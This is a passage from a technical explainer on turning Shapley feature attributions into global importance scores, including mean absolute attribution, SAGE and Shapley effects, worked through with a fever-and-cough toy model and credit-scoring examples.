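| **Mean absolute attribution** | | 20 | 20 | | 20 | 25 |
| **Root mean square** | | 22.4 | 22.4 | | 22.4 | 26.9 |

In the modified model, the mean absolute attribution and the root mean square both correctly rank cough above fever. The signed mean is zero for both symptoms in both models.

### Why the signed mean is zero

Every feature of every model has a signed mean of zero if the analyst uses the conditional value function and explains the whole population. To prove this, write $v_x(S)$ for the value function of person $x$. It is the average prediction among the people who share that person's values for the features in $S$. If we average it over everyone, we are averaging group averages, with each group weighted by its size, and the result is the overall average:

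$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[v_x(S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S\right]\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\right] \quad \text{for every } S$$

In the original model, for example, knowing whether a patient has a fever gives $v = 40$ for the half who do and $v = 0$ for the half who don't. The average is 20, the same as when nothing is known. Since the average of $v$ is the same for every set of features, a feature's marginal contribution to any given set averages zero over the population. An attribution is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with the same weights for everyone, so it averages zero too.

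The proof also works for the interventional value function if the features are independent. The cases this function assembles from two people's values then have the same distribution as real cases, so the average of $v$ is again $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ for every $S$.

When features are correlated, the average of the interventional $v$ can depend on which features are known. Suppose fever and cough always occur together and half of all patients have both. The original model's average score is then 40. Knowing only the fever gives $v = 40$ for the sick and 0 for the healthy, which averages 20. Knowing both symptoms brings the average back to 40. So the first known symptom lowers $v$ by 20 on average, and the second raises it by 20.

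Each symptom comes first in half of the orderings, so the signed mean is still zero. The signed mean is zero for every model as long as the people being explained also serve as the reference data. Chen and colleagues prove, in their paper on series of models, that an interventional attribution is the average of the attributions computed against each reference person separately. To explain person A against person B, we replace B's values with A's one at a time and record how the score changes at each step. If we explain B against A in the reverse order, we go through the same intermediate cases backwards, so each feature's change has the same size and the opposite sign. Every pair of people is compared in both directions, so the attributions cancel when we average them.

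Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, noticed this cancellation and called the resulting totals of zero "uninteresting". They wrote that it also affects attributions against a baseline, but attributions against a single reference case don't always cancel. If the only reference case is a patient with neither symptom, the original model's attributions are 40 for each symptom in the patient with both and 0 for everyone else, so each symptom has a signed mean of 10.

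The signed mean can also differ from zero when the people whose predictions are being explained are not the people in the reference data. The two patients with a fever have fever attributions of 30 and 10, which average 20, and cough attributions of 30 and −30, which average 0. Their average score is 40, compared with 20 for all patients, so fever accounts for the whole difference. A group's signed means measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between the group's average prediction and that of the reference data. For this reason, an analyst who explains predictions for new applicants against a sample of old ones will usually find small nonzero signed means.

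The combined number also depends on what the attributions explain. Their signed mean is informative and still satisfies the axioms if the attributions explain the model's error, as Covert and colleagues propose, or the probability the model gives to the correct answer, as in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019).

### The bars no longer add up

Ordinary attributions cancel out over a whole population, so the analyst has to remove their signs to get anything other than zero, but the absolute values no longer satisfy efficiency. In the original model, the mean absolute attributions of fever and cough add up to 40, while the four predictions differ from their average by 60, 20, 20 and 20 points, a mean of 30.

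The extra 10 points come from the two patients who have only one symptom. Each has attributions of 10 and −30, which partly offset each other and leave the prediction 20 points below the average, but their absolute values add up to 40. In general, the bars add up to at least the average distance of a prediction from the mean. They equal that distance only if nobody has both positive and negative attributions.

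A single prediction often has both positive and negative attributions. Mase and colleagues fitted a model of survival to the records of 1,045 Titanic passengers and computed attributions with a conditional method that compares each passenger only with real passengers. Many men outside the lowest class had a negative attribution for their sex and a positive one for their class.

The root mean square has a similar defect. In the original model, the two values add up to 44.7, while the standard deviation of the predictions is 34.6. Without the square root, the totals still differ, since the mean squares add up to 1,000 and the variance is 1,200. The difference of 200 arises because the attributions of fever and cough are correlated across patients. In a model that adds up the effects of independent features, the mean squares do sum to the variance. Other measures apply the Shapley value to the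 variance itself, so the features' shares add up to it exactly even when features interact.

Analysts sometimes divide each bar by the sum of all the bars and report percentages. For a single prediction, a similar calculation with the signed attributions is meaningful because they sum to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The sum of the bars doesn't generally equal any such difference, so "fever accounts for half" means half of the total length of the bars, not half of the variation in the scores.

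*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that efficiency is the critical property for explaining models, because it links the attributions to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. The paper gives much less weight to the other axioms, which concern only how the values of the different sets are condensed into one number per feature. The mean absolute attribution therefore gives up efficiency, the axiom the paper values most.

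### Two models cannot be combined from their charts

Mean absolute attribution also fails linearity. Suppose the hospital adds to the original model a second model that deducts 40 points for a cough. In the second model, cough has an attribution of −20 for patients who cough and 20 for the others, so its mean absolute attribution is 20, the same as in the original model. Adding the two attributions for each patient gives 10, −10, −10 and 10, in the order of the table. The combined model's mean absolute attribution for cough is 10, although the two models' separate values add up to 40.

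Part of linearity still holds. Doubling every score doubles the bars, and reversing the sign of every score leaves them unchanged. If two models are added together, a feature's bar can't be longer than the sum of its bars in the two models. These properties also hold for the root mean square. But a bank that averages two models' scores can't calculate the new chart from the two old ones. It has to average the two models' signed attributions for each applicant before removing the signs.

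Another oddity of the combined model is that the bar for cough shrinks from 20 to 10, even though the average size of cough's effect stays at 40 points. In the original model, a cough adds 80 points for patients with a fever and nothing for the rest. In the combined model, it adds 40 points for patients with a fever and deducts 40 for the others.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) explains how this can happen. An attribution is the sum of a feature's own effect, called the main effect, and its share of the interactions with other features. These two parts can have opposite signs and cancel before the analyst takes the absolute value. In the original model, the main effect of fever is 20 for patients with fever and −20 for those without it. Fever's half of the interaction with cough is 10 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −10 for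 patients with only one. Adding the two parts gives the attributions of 30, 10, −30 and −10.

The interaction makes two of these attributions larger in size and two smaller, by the same amount, so it doesn't change their mean absolute value. A model without the interaction, scoring the four patients 60, 20, 20 and −20, would also have two bars of length 20. An auditor could not use the chart to tell the two models apart, although in the original a fever matters only for patients who cough. The root mean square differs between the models, at 22.4 with the interaction and 20 without it. The paper suggests either reporting the interactions separately or taking the absolute value of each part before adding them, which gives fever 30 in the original model and 20 in the model without the interaction.

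Removing the signs also removes the direction of an effect. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) constructs a model with one squared feature, whose very high and very low values both raise the output, and one linear feature. If the squared feature's coefficient is large enough, that feature has the longer bar, but its coefficient in the best linear approximation to the model is exactly zero. Blood pressure could behave like this in a model of mortality, so an auditor who sees a long bar for it can't infer that higher blood pressure raises the predicted risk.

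### Which axioms survive

The dummy axiom and symmetry carry over to all three summaries. A feature that adds nothing to any set of features for any person has an attribution of zero in every row, so its summary is zero. Two features that are interchangeable in every person's game have the same attribution in each row, so their summaries are equal.

The dummy axiom does not guarantee its converse, that a feature with zero importance is unused by the model. A signed mean of zero does not show whether the model uses the feature, whereas the other two summaries are zero only if the feature's attribution is zero for everyone in the table. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds a cosine of one feature to a sine of another. Each feature's attribution is zero at certain values, although the model uses both. The paper therefore recommends checking whether the variance of a feature's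 attributions is above zero. When the signed mean is zero, this variance is the square of the root mean square.

The consistency axiom is the hardest to extend to a population, because it compares two models for one person. If the hospital switches from the modified model back to the original, cough's marginal contributions for the patient with a fever and no cough rise from −25 to −20 and from −45 to −40. Cough's attribution therefore rises from −35 to −30, as the axiom requires, but its absolute value falls from 35 to 30.

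For the patients who do cough, the same change lowers the marginal contributions of cough, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. Over the whole population, a feature's marginal contributions to each set average zero in both the old model and the new one, so if they rise for some people, they must fall for others. The axiom's condition can therefore hold for everyone only if none of the contributions has changed, so the axiom can't be used to rank two models by a feature's attributions across a population. With correlated features and the interventional value function, the same conclusion follows because the attributions themselves average zero.

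Lundberg and colleagues were right to count the longer bar for cough in the modified model as a success for the mean absolute attribution. But the axiom didn't guarantee that result, which we know from calculating it for that model. A different change, the 40-point deduction, halved the bar for cough.

Dropping the signs can also reverse the order of two features of the same model. For the patient with a fever and no cough, fever adds more than cough to every set of features that contains neither. Symmetry and consistency therefore guarantee that fever's attribution (10) is at least as high as cough's (−30). Without the signs, cough ranks first with 30.

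| Axiom | Signed mean | Mean absolute attribution and root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Holds, but the total for a whole population is zero | Fails |
| Symmetry | Holds | Holds |
| Dummy | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds | Fails |
| Consistency | Holds for a subgroup, has no force for a whole population | Fails for a subgroup, has no force for a whole population |

To compare two models, an analyst can subtract their attributions before aggregating. Dibaeinia and Sinha trained one model on cells from people with Alzheimer's disease and another on cells from people without it. For each cell, they took the difference between a gene's attributions under the two models, then calculated the root mean square of these differences. For cough, the attributions in the original model and the version with the 40-point deduction differ by 20 points for every patient, so the result is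 20, although the two bars differ by only 10. The method measures how much a feature's role has changed, but not whether the model now relies on it more or less.

### Can local and global scores agree?

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) proposes two requirements for how a feature's scores for individuals should relate to its score for a population. They are meant to rule out confusing results, such as age being crucial to a loan model overall but playing no part in the prediction for any particular person.

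Value consistency concerns the games. For every set of features, the global value must be the average of the individual values. Importance consistency concerns the scores, and requires a feature's global score to be the average of its individual scores. If $\nu_x$ is the game for person $x$, $\nu$ the global game and $\varphi_i$ the rule that scores feature $i$, the two requirements are

$$\nu(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\nu_x(S)\right] \ \text{ for every } S, \qquad \varphi_i(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\varphi_i(\nu_x)\right]$$

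Together they mean that an analyst who averages the games and then scores the features must get the same result as one who scores the features for each person and then averages the scores.

Harel and colleagues prove that marginal contribution feature importance, or MCI, can't meet both requirements. MCI gives each feature its largest marginal contribution to any set. Its inventors wanted a measure for studying the data behind a model, and taking the maximum is useful for that. If two columns contain the same information, a Shapley value splits the credit between them, whereas MCI gives each the full amount, so a researcher won't overlook a relevant gene because another duplicates it. MCI is also the only rule with these three properties: a feature's score is at least what it adds to all the others together, removing other features from the analysis never raises its score, and no rule with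 the first two properties gives lower scores.

The clash arises because different people can have their maximum at different sets. The proof uses two people and two features, with these values:

| Known features | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First feature | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the first person, the second feature contributes 1 on its own and 2 when it joins the first, so its MCI score is 2. For the second person, it contributes 1 or 0, so its score is 1. The average of the two scores is 1.5. In the average game, however, the second feature contributes 1 in both cases, and its score is 1. The printed proof contains some arithmetic slips, but the corrected figures support the same conclusion:

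| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| MCI, averaged over the two people | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI of the average game | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value, averaged over the two people | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the average game | 0.5 | 1 |

The theorem rules out consistency between individuals and populations only for scores with the three MCI properties, though the paper's title and abstract might suggest that it applies to every score. The Shapley value is linear, so applying it to the average of the individual games gives the same result as applying it to each game and averaging the results. It therefore satisfies both requirements whenever the global game is the average of the individual ones.

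For predictions, though, the average game is usually useless. Under the conditions of the zero-mean proof, its value is the same for every set of features, so its Shapley values are all zero. Age could then matter for every applicant and still have a global score of zero, the reverse of Harel and colleagues' confusing loan model. The requirements ensure that individual and global attributions agree, but not that the global score is useful.

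The mean absolute attribution avoids both versions of the puzzle, because it is positive exactly when the feature has a nonzero attribution for someone. But it fails the combined test, as MCI does, because taking an absolute value, like taking a maximum, is not a linear operation. In the original model, the absolute values of fever's Shapley values average 20, but the absolute value of its Shapley value in the average game is 0.

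Absolute values are unnecessary when the Shapley game measures how much variance the features explain. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) points out that the variance explained by a set of features can't fall when another feature joins the set, so no marginal contribution is negative. A prediction, however, can rise or fall when a feature becomes known, so its attributions can be positive or negative and can cancel.

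### How applied papers describe consistency

The word "consistent" has led some applied researchers to expect more from the axiom than it provides. Duckworth, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, trained a model on 29,084 hospital stays in Southampton to predict how much care patients would need after leaving. They list as a strength of SHAP that it is "globally consistent", by which they mean that "explanations can be consistently aggregated across multiple predictions". On this basis, they chart the features' relative importance for each level of care. The axiom compares two models at one input and doesn't cover aggregation, whereas the chart compares features and groups of patients under one model.

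An earlier paper with the same first author, *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021), defines consistency differently. It studies a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, and describes Shapley values as consistent because "the values add up to the actual prediction of the model". This is the efficiency axiom, except that under efficiency the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The paper adds that consistency means Shapley values "can also be used to check the global importance of a feature".

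Efficiency gives some support to averaging because it puts every patient's attributions in the units of the model's output, so their average is meaningful. But it doesn't make the average absolute value a fair division of anything. Because admission rates changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers also divided each patient's absolute attributions by their sum. Each patient's shares then add up to 1, which makes different weeks easier to compare. However, a patient with two attributions of 30 now counts as much as one with two attributions of 0.3.

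The misunderstanding may come partly from the 2018 paper on tree models, in which Lundberg and colleagues wrote that without consistency "it is impossible to reliably compare feature attribution values". This makes consistency necessary for comparing features, but readers can easily take it as sufficient, and then extend the claim from one person's attributions to averages across people.

Other medical papers distinguish the ideas. *Differentiation of intestinal tuberculosis and Crohn's disease* correctly states the axiom as a comparison of two models on one input. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* lists the consistency of individual explanations as one advantage of SHAP and their aggregation into a global picture as another.

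*Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk*, a study of infections in people with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, also cites the axiom as one reason for choosing SHAP. Another reason was the need for a measure that could be averaged across an ensemble of different models to produce a single ranking. Linearity justifies averaging one patient's signed attributions across the models, as long as the ensemble averages the models' outputs. Averaging the models' bars instead gives only an upper limit on the length of the ensemble's own bar, and the ranking can differ from the one that the ensemble's attributions would give.

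## Global measures for which averaging is exact

Shapley values are linear, so averaging a feature's signed attributions gives its Shapley value in the average of the individual games. The global values therefore satisfy all five axioms in that game, including efficiency. When the games are built from predictions, the value of the average game usually changes little as features are added, so an analyst who wants to keep the signs needs individual games whose value tends to rise when a feature is informative, whether it raises or lowers the prediction. Researchers have built such games from the model's error, from the probability it gives to the correct answer, and from the variance of its predictions.

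### The reduction in loss

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the actual outcome, for example by squaring the difference between them. Covert and colleagues used loss functions to define SAGE, which stands for Shapley additive global importance. Let $f_S(x_S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, $y$ the actual outcome and $\ell$ the loss. The game for one person and the global game are

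$$v_{x,y}(S)=\ell\left(f_\emptyset,y\right)-\ell\left(f_S(x_S),y\right),\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_\emptyset,Y\right)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_S(X_S),Y\right)\right]$$

The Shapley values of the first game are loss attributions, signed so that a positive number means a smaller error. The second game is the average of the first over all people, so a feature's SAGE value is the average of its loss attributions. The SAGE values add up to how much the features together reduce the loss, compared with giving everyone the average prediction.

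The table shows this for the original fever-and-cough model, using squared error and assuming that the true scores match the model's outputs.

| | Squared error of the average prediction | Loss attribution of fever | Loss attribution of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Fever only | 400 | −600 | 1,000 |
| Cough only | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |
| Neither | 400 | 200 | 200 |
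| **Average** | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |

The correct score for the patient with only a fever is 0. If the fever becomes known first, the prediction moves from 20 to 40 and the squared error rises from 400 to 1,600. If it becomes known second, the prediction stays at 0, where the absence of a cough has already brought it. Fever's loss attribution is the average of −1,200 and 0, or −600. The two averages in the bottom row add up to 1,200, which is all the error that could be removed.

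Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional value function but use the interventional one in their experiments. The SAGE values have the same sum either way, since the two functions agree when no features are known and when all are. The sum can be divided differently among the features, as with single predictions. Covert and colleagues point out that under the interventional version, a sensitive attribute such as race could have a value of zero even though the model depends on postcode.

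To estimate the values, the software draws a person with a known outcome, puts the features in a random order, reveals them one at a time and records how much each step reduces the loss. It repeats this with other people and other orders, then averages the results. Since only the average matters, the explanation for any one person doesn't have to be accurate. Covert and colleagues compared this with computing accurate loss attributions for each person and then averaging them, which took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations to reach the same values. They acknowledge that accepting less accurate individual explanations would have narrowed the gap, but those explanations would then have been too noisy to use.

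### SAGE in experiments

Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of a feature set's SAGE values indicates how well a model can do with only those features. For each of five datasets, they drew thousands of random sets of features, trained a new model on each set, and correlated the models' performance with the sums of the SAGE values. They did the same for other importance measures. In the table, "single-feature models" scores a feature by how well a model trained on it alone performs, and "leaving one out" by how much worse a model performs when trained without it.

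| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation importance | Single-feature models | Leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer genes | 50 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |

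SAGE has the highest correlation on three datasets and comes close on the other two, but it never beats permutation importance by more than 0.003. The test was also fairly easy. The sets ranged from very small to very large, and larger sets usually give better models as well as larger sums, so even a method that gave every feature the same positive score would have shown some correlation. The clearest result is that leaving features out one at a time fails. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing any one of them barely affects performance. With 784 pixels, no method's sums predicted performance well.

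Another experiment used test data with deliberate errors to evaluate a model that predicts the outcome of a bank's telephone sales calls. One version of the data moved every month forward by one, and two others changed the unit of call duration from minutes to seconds or to hours. Each error reduced the model's accuracy. The SAGE value for the month fell far below its level on clean data, and the SAGE values for call duration also changed visibly.

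A mean absolute attribution can miss such an error. Suppose the hospital's new software reverses the fever column, so that it shows a fever for exactly the patients who don't have one. The model still receives the four combinations of fever and cough equally often, so the bars stay at 20 and 20. The SAGE values, previously 600 and 600, become −1,800 for fever and −200 for cough. They add up to −2,000, so the hospital would now do better to give everyone the average score. Cough has a negative value even though its column is correct, because the model uses it together with the reversed fever column. A negative value is therefore a good reason to look for an error, but the error may be in another feature.

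### The probability given to the true class

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider models that give a probability to each possible class, such as "will default" and "will repay". For each person, they explain the probability that the model gave to the class the person actually belonged to. If $f_y(x)$ is the probability of class $y$ for person $x$, and $\phi_i(f_y,x)$ is feature $i$'s attribution for that probability, the global Shapley value and its sum are

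$$\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\phi_i(f_y,x)\right],\qquad \sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[f_y(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x'}\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[f_y(x')\right]$$

The first term of the sum is the average probability that the model gives to the truth. The second is what that average would be if each person received the probabilities of someone chosen at random.

With two classes, a feature's attribution for repayment is its attribution for default with the sign reversed. A feature therefore has a positive global value if it tends to raise the predicted risk of people who default and lower that of people who repay. This is why the average isn't zero, whereas the average attribution for the predictions themselves usually is.

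We can read the original fever-and-cough model's score of 80 as an 80% probability of disease. Suppose this is right, so that 80% of the patients with both symptoms have the disease and nobody else does. The model then assigns an average probability of 92% to patients' true disease status, compared with 68% if each patient is given a random patient's prediction instead. Fever and cough each receive 12 of the 24 percentage points of difference.

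Frye and colleagues describe a global value as the portion of the model's accuracy due to the feature. Accuracy here means the share of correct answers we would get by drawing each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. A doctor who always chose the more likely class would be right for 95% of the patients, and one who ignored the symptoms and always chose "no disease" would be right for 80%. The gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore 15 points, compared with 24 when answers are drawn at random.

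The paper *Asymmetric Shapley values* applies these values to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a small global value under the ordinary symmetric rule. When the researchers allowed only orderings that put age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation, sex had the largest value, at about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The total was the same in both cases, and sex gained credit that the symmetric rule had given to features it helps to predict.

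Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues also compared the global values with the results of retraining. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and used the Shapley formula to divide the forests' accuracy among the features. The resulting values agreed with the original model's global values under the conditional value function. This supports using the conditional values to learn which features are predictive in the data, at least where the data are simple enough to estimate the conditional averages directly.

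Under the interventional value function, a global value can be negative even for a model that fits the data perfectly. In one example from Frye and colleagues, the two features can be read as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and the outcome as death. Severe cases get more treatment and die more often, but at any given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. When only intensive treatment is known, the interventional function combines it with the severity of randomly chosen patients, many of them mildly ill, so the predicted risk is too low for the patients who actually get such treatment. Treatment then has a negative global value, which wrongly suggests that the model would perform better without it. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative value in real data, for a model that estimates the age of abalone from closely correlated weights and lengths.

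### Variance explained

The third game needs no outcomes. The statistician Art Owen proposed it in 2014, in work on computer simulations, where engineers want to know which inputs cause a simulation's output to vary. The value of a set of features is the variance of the predictions that we could make from those features alone:

$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S\right]\right)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)\right)^2\right]$$

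In the second form, this is again an average of individual games. Each person's game is the squared distance between the prediction from the known features and the average prediction. The global values add up to the variance of the model's output. Song, Nelson and Staum named them Shapley effects in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016). Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) connect them with games that explain a single change in a model's output.

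For the fever-and-cough models, we need the variance for each set of known features. In the original model, for example, knowing whether a patient has a fever gives a prediction of 40 for half of the patients and 0 for the other half, so the variance is 400.

| Known features | Original model: predictions | Variance | Modified model: predictions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
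| Fever | 40 or 0 | 400 | 45 or 5 | 400 |
| Cough | 40 or 0 | 400 | 50 or 0 | 625 |
| Both | 80, 0, 0 or 0 | 1,200 | 90, 0, 10 or 0 | 1,425 |

In the original model, each symptom contributes 400 if it comes first and 800 if it comes second. Each has a Shapley effect of 600, and the two add up to 1,200. In the modified model, fever still contributes 400 or 800, so its effect is still 600. Cough contributes 625 or 1,025, so its effect is 825, and the total is 1,425.

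The gain, an older measure for tree models, consists of the marginal contributions in this game for the one order in which the tree splits. The Shapley effects average the marginal contributions over both orders, so cough's score no longer falls when the model relies on it more.

The variance game also explains the 200 points that were missing when we squared the attributions. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate a theorem of Owen's for independent features. If $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the effect that belongs to the features in $S$ jointly, and to no smaller set, then

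$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|}$$

In the original model, the two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 400. Each symptom's Shapley effect is its own 400 plus half of the interaction's, or 600. An ordinary attribution also includes half of the interaction, but squaring it turns the half into a quarter, so the result for each symptom is only 500. The bars were 20 and 20 both in this model and in the one without an interaction, but the Shapley effects distinguish the two models because both effects are 400 when there is no interaction.

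The global values of two models still can't generally be added to get those of the combined model, because linearity applies to games and the variance of a sum is generally not the sum of the variances. Cough has an effect of 600 in the original model and 400 in the model that deducts 40 points for a cough, but 200 in the combined model. SAGE has the same problem with squared error. Frye and colleagues' values avoid it because each person's game is a probability, not a squared probability. If a bank averages the probabilities from two models, it can average their global values too.

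Owen and Prieur argue for Shapley effects when features are correlated. An older way of dividing variance among correlated features can give negative values, so a feature the model ignores, whose value is zero, can rank above one it uses. It is also undefined when some combinations of feature values never occur, as is common in records of real people. Shapley effects always exist if the variance is finite, and they are never negative. But like other conditional measures, they can give credit to features the model ignores. For example, if two normally distributed features each have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, and the model returns the first, the second feature's effect is $\rho^2/2$.

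Covert and colleagues show that SAGE with squared error gives the same values as the variance game if the model's prediction is always the true expected outcome. Frye and colleagues' values under the conditional function are exactly twice the Shapley effects when there are two classes and the probabilities are correct. In the fever-and-cough example, each Shapley effect is 600 squared percentage points, or 0.06 on the probability scale, and doubling it gives the 12 percentage points found above. The measures differ when the model is wrong. Reversing the fever column drastically changes the SAGE values but leaves both Shapley effects at 600, because the scores vary as much as before.

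### Confidence intervals

An analyst computes all these values from a sample of people, so they differ from the values for the whole population. Covert and colleagues attached 95% intervals to their SAGE estimates, based on how much the recorded loss reductions vary between repetitions. These intervals shrink as the software runs longer, even if the sample is as small as the 100 test cases in the German credit data, so they mostly measure the error from stopping the calculation early. Burk and colleagues, in *xplainfi* (2026), left them out of the inference methods in their R package because it is unclear how often they contain the true value. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), by Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, calls the arguments for these intervals heuristic. It develops a theory for interventional attributions and leaves the conditional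 case open.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, estimates a conditional measure that resembles SAGE with squared error. The error is the distance from the model's own full prediction instead of the actual outcome, so the measure's values are Shapley effects. Gnasso divides the sample into three parts, estimates the joint distribution of the features from two of them, and uses it to compute a feature's value for each person in the third. The parts rotate until everyone has a value. The average of these values estimates the feature's importance, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size is the standard error. The method can be this simple because the global value is an ordinary average of individual ones.

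The squared differences need a correction because the software estimates each partial prediction from a limited number of random draws. For the patient with both symptoms, when only the fever is known, the partial prediction is 40 and its squared difference from the score of 80 is 1,600. With 20 draws, each equally likely to be 80 or 0, the estimated prediction varies around 40 and the squared difference averages 1,680. Gnasso splits the draws in half, calculates the difference from each half, and multiplies the two differences. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product averages exactly 1,600.

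In simulations with 500 cases and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those features contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not solve the problem. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance value for a group of features this closely correlated.

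The paper also establishes when a feature's importance is exactly zero. In this game, a feature's marginal contribution to a set is an average of squares:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\right)^2\right]$$

The contributions can't be negative, so they can't cancel, and the importance is zero only if every contribution is zero. In that case, learning the feature doesn't change the expected prediction for any person, whatever else is known, except in cases with probability zero.

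This is a demanding condition. In one simulation, the model was $2x_1+x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The true conditional importance of $x_2$ was 1.28, and its estimate was significantly above zero in all 60 repetitions. The estimate of its interventional importance, whose true value is zero, was significantly above zero in 5% of them. Gnasso also analysed two real datasets, one of concrete strength and one of California house prices, and found all eight features significant in each. This reveals little about which features the models use, because a feature that is merely correlated with a used one will normally pass the test too.

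The theory doesn't cover features whose importance is exactly zero, because it assumes that a feature's individual values vary between people, and for these features the values are all zero. The claim that the test rarely gives false positives therefore depends on simulations, in which it wrongly rejected zero importance in 5% of 80 repetitions.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, regard credit for unused features as a defect. They propose that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE fails this requirement, but they prove that interventional SAGE meets it under standard assumptions if the model has learned the true relationship. In their simulation with ten correlated features, conditional SAGE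 and two related measures assigned importance to an irrelevant feature, while interventional SAGE did not. They write that conditional SAGE is zero only for a feature that is independent of the outcome and of all other features. This is slightly too strict, since two irrelevant features correlated only with each other would both score zero.

### What an auditor gains

In the modified fever-and-cough model, cough accounts for 825 of the 1,425 units of variance in the scores, or 58%. Percentages from a bar chart of mean absolute attributions can't be read this way. Averaging attributions with their signs kept can also divide a gap between two groups among the features, as in *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020).

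The auditor must still choose the game that fits the question. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a sensitivity game, which concerns a model's predictions, from a risk game, which concerns its performance. The variance game is a sensitivity game and SAGE is a risk game, and they can give the same feature very different values. Suppose renting a home truly raises an applicant's risk score by 5 points and owning one lowers it by 5, but a bank's model uses 10 points each way. Half of the applicants rent, independently of everything else. Without this feature, the model's scores would be 5 points too low for renters and 5 too high for owners. With it, they are 5 too high for renters and 5 too low for owners. The feature doesn't change the squared error, so its SAGE value is zero, although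 it moves every applicant's score by 10 points. If renting had no real connection with default, the SAGE value would be −100. Renting would then rank below features that the model never uses, and an auditor who read the ranking as a list of what drives the scores would look at it last.

Shapley effects would give renting a value of 100 in both cases, but they measure importance to the score rather than to the decision an applicant receives. If the hospital treats every patient who scores above 50, it treats the same patients under the original and modified models, and fever and cough matter equally to the treatment decision in both. The Shapley effects of 600 and 825 in the modified model reflect a difference between scores of 0 and 10, which doesn't affect anyone's treatment. An auditor can avoid this problem by applying the variance game to the decision, coded as 1 or 0. *Fairness Analysis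 with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) takes this approach and divides the variance of a decision function among its inputs.

Keeping the signs also lets a feature's benefit to many people offset its harm to a few. If knowing how long applicants have lived at their address reduces the squared error by 50 for 90% of them and increases it by 300 for the other 10%, the SAGE value is 45 − 30 = 15. The feature appears mildly useful, and the chart doesn't show that it makes predictions much worse for 10% of applicants. To find those applicants, the auditor needs individual loss attributions, but SAGE's fast algorithm saves time by not computing each one accurately. Loss attributions also require known outcomes, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

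## When a small or zero attribution does not mean the feature is unused

When an analyst averages signed attributions, a feature's effects on different people can offset each other. Effects can also cancel within a single person's attribution, because a Shapley attribution is itself an average of marginal contributions. A value near zero may mean that the model did not use the feature, or that the feature had opposing effects that canceled out.

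### Two contributions that cancel

Suppose a credit model uses two facts about an applicant, $a$ and $b$, each coded as 1 or −1. They are independent, and both values are equally common. The score is

$$f(a,b) = 1.1a + 2.1ab$$

and the bank approves the loan if the score is positive. The average score is 0. An applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$ scores 1.1 − 2.1 = −1.0, so the bank refuses.

When only $a$ is known, $v$ is 1.1, because the second term averages to zero over $b$. When only $b$ is known, $v$ is 0, because the whole score changes sign with $a$.

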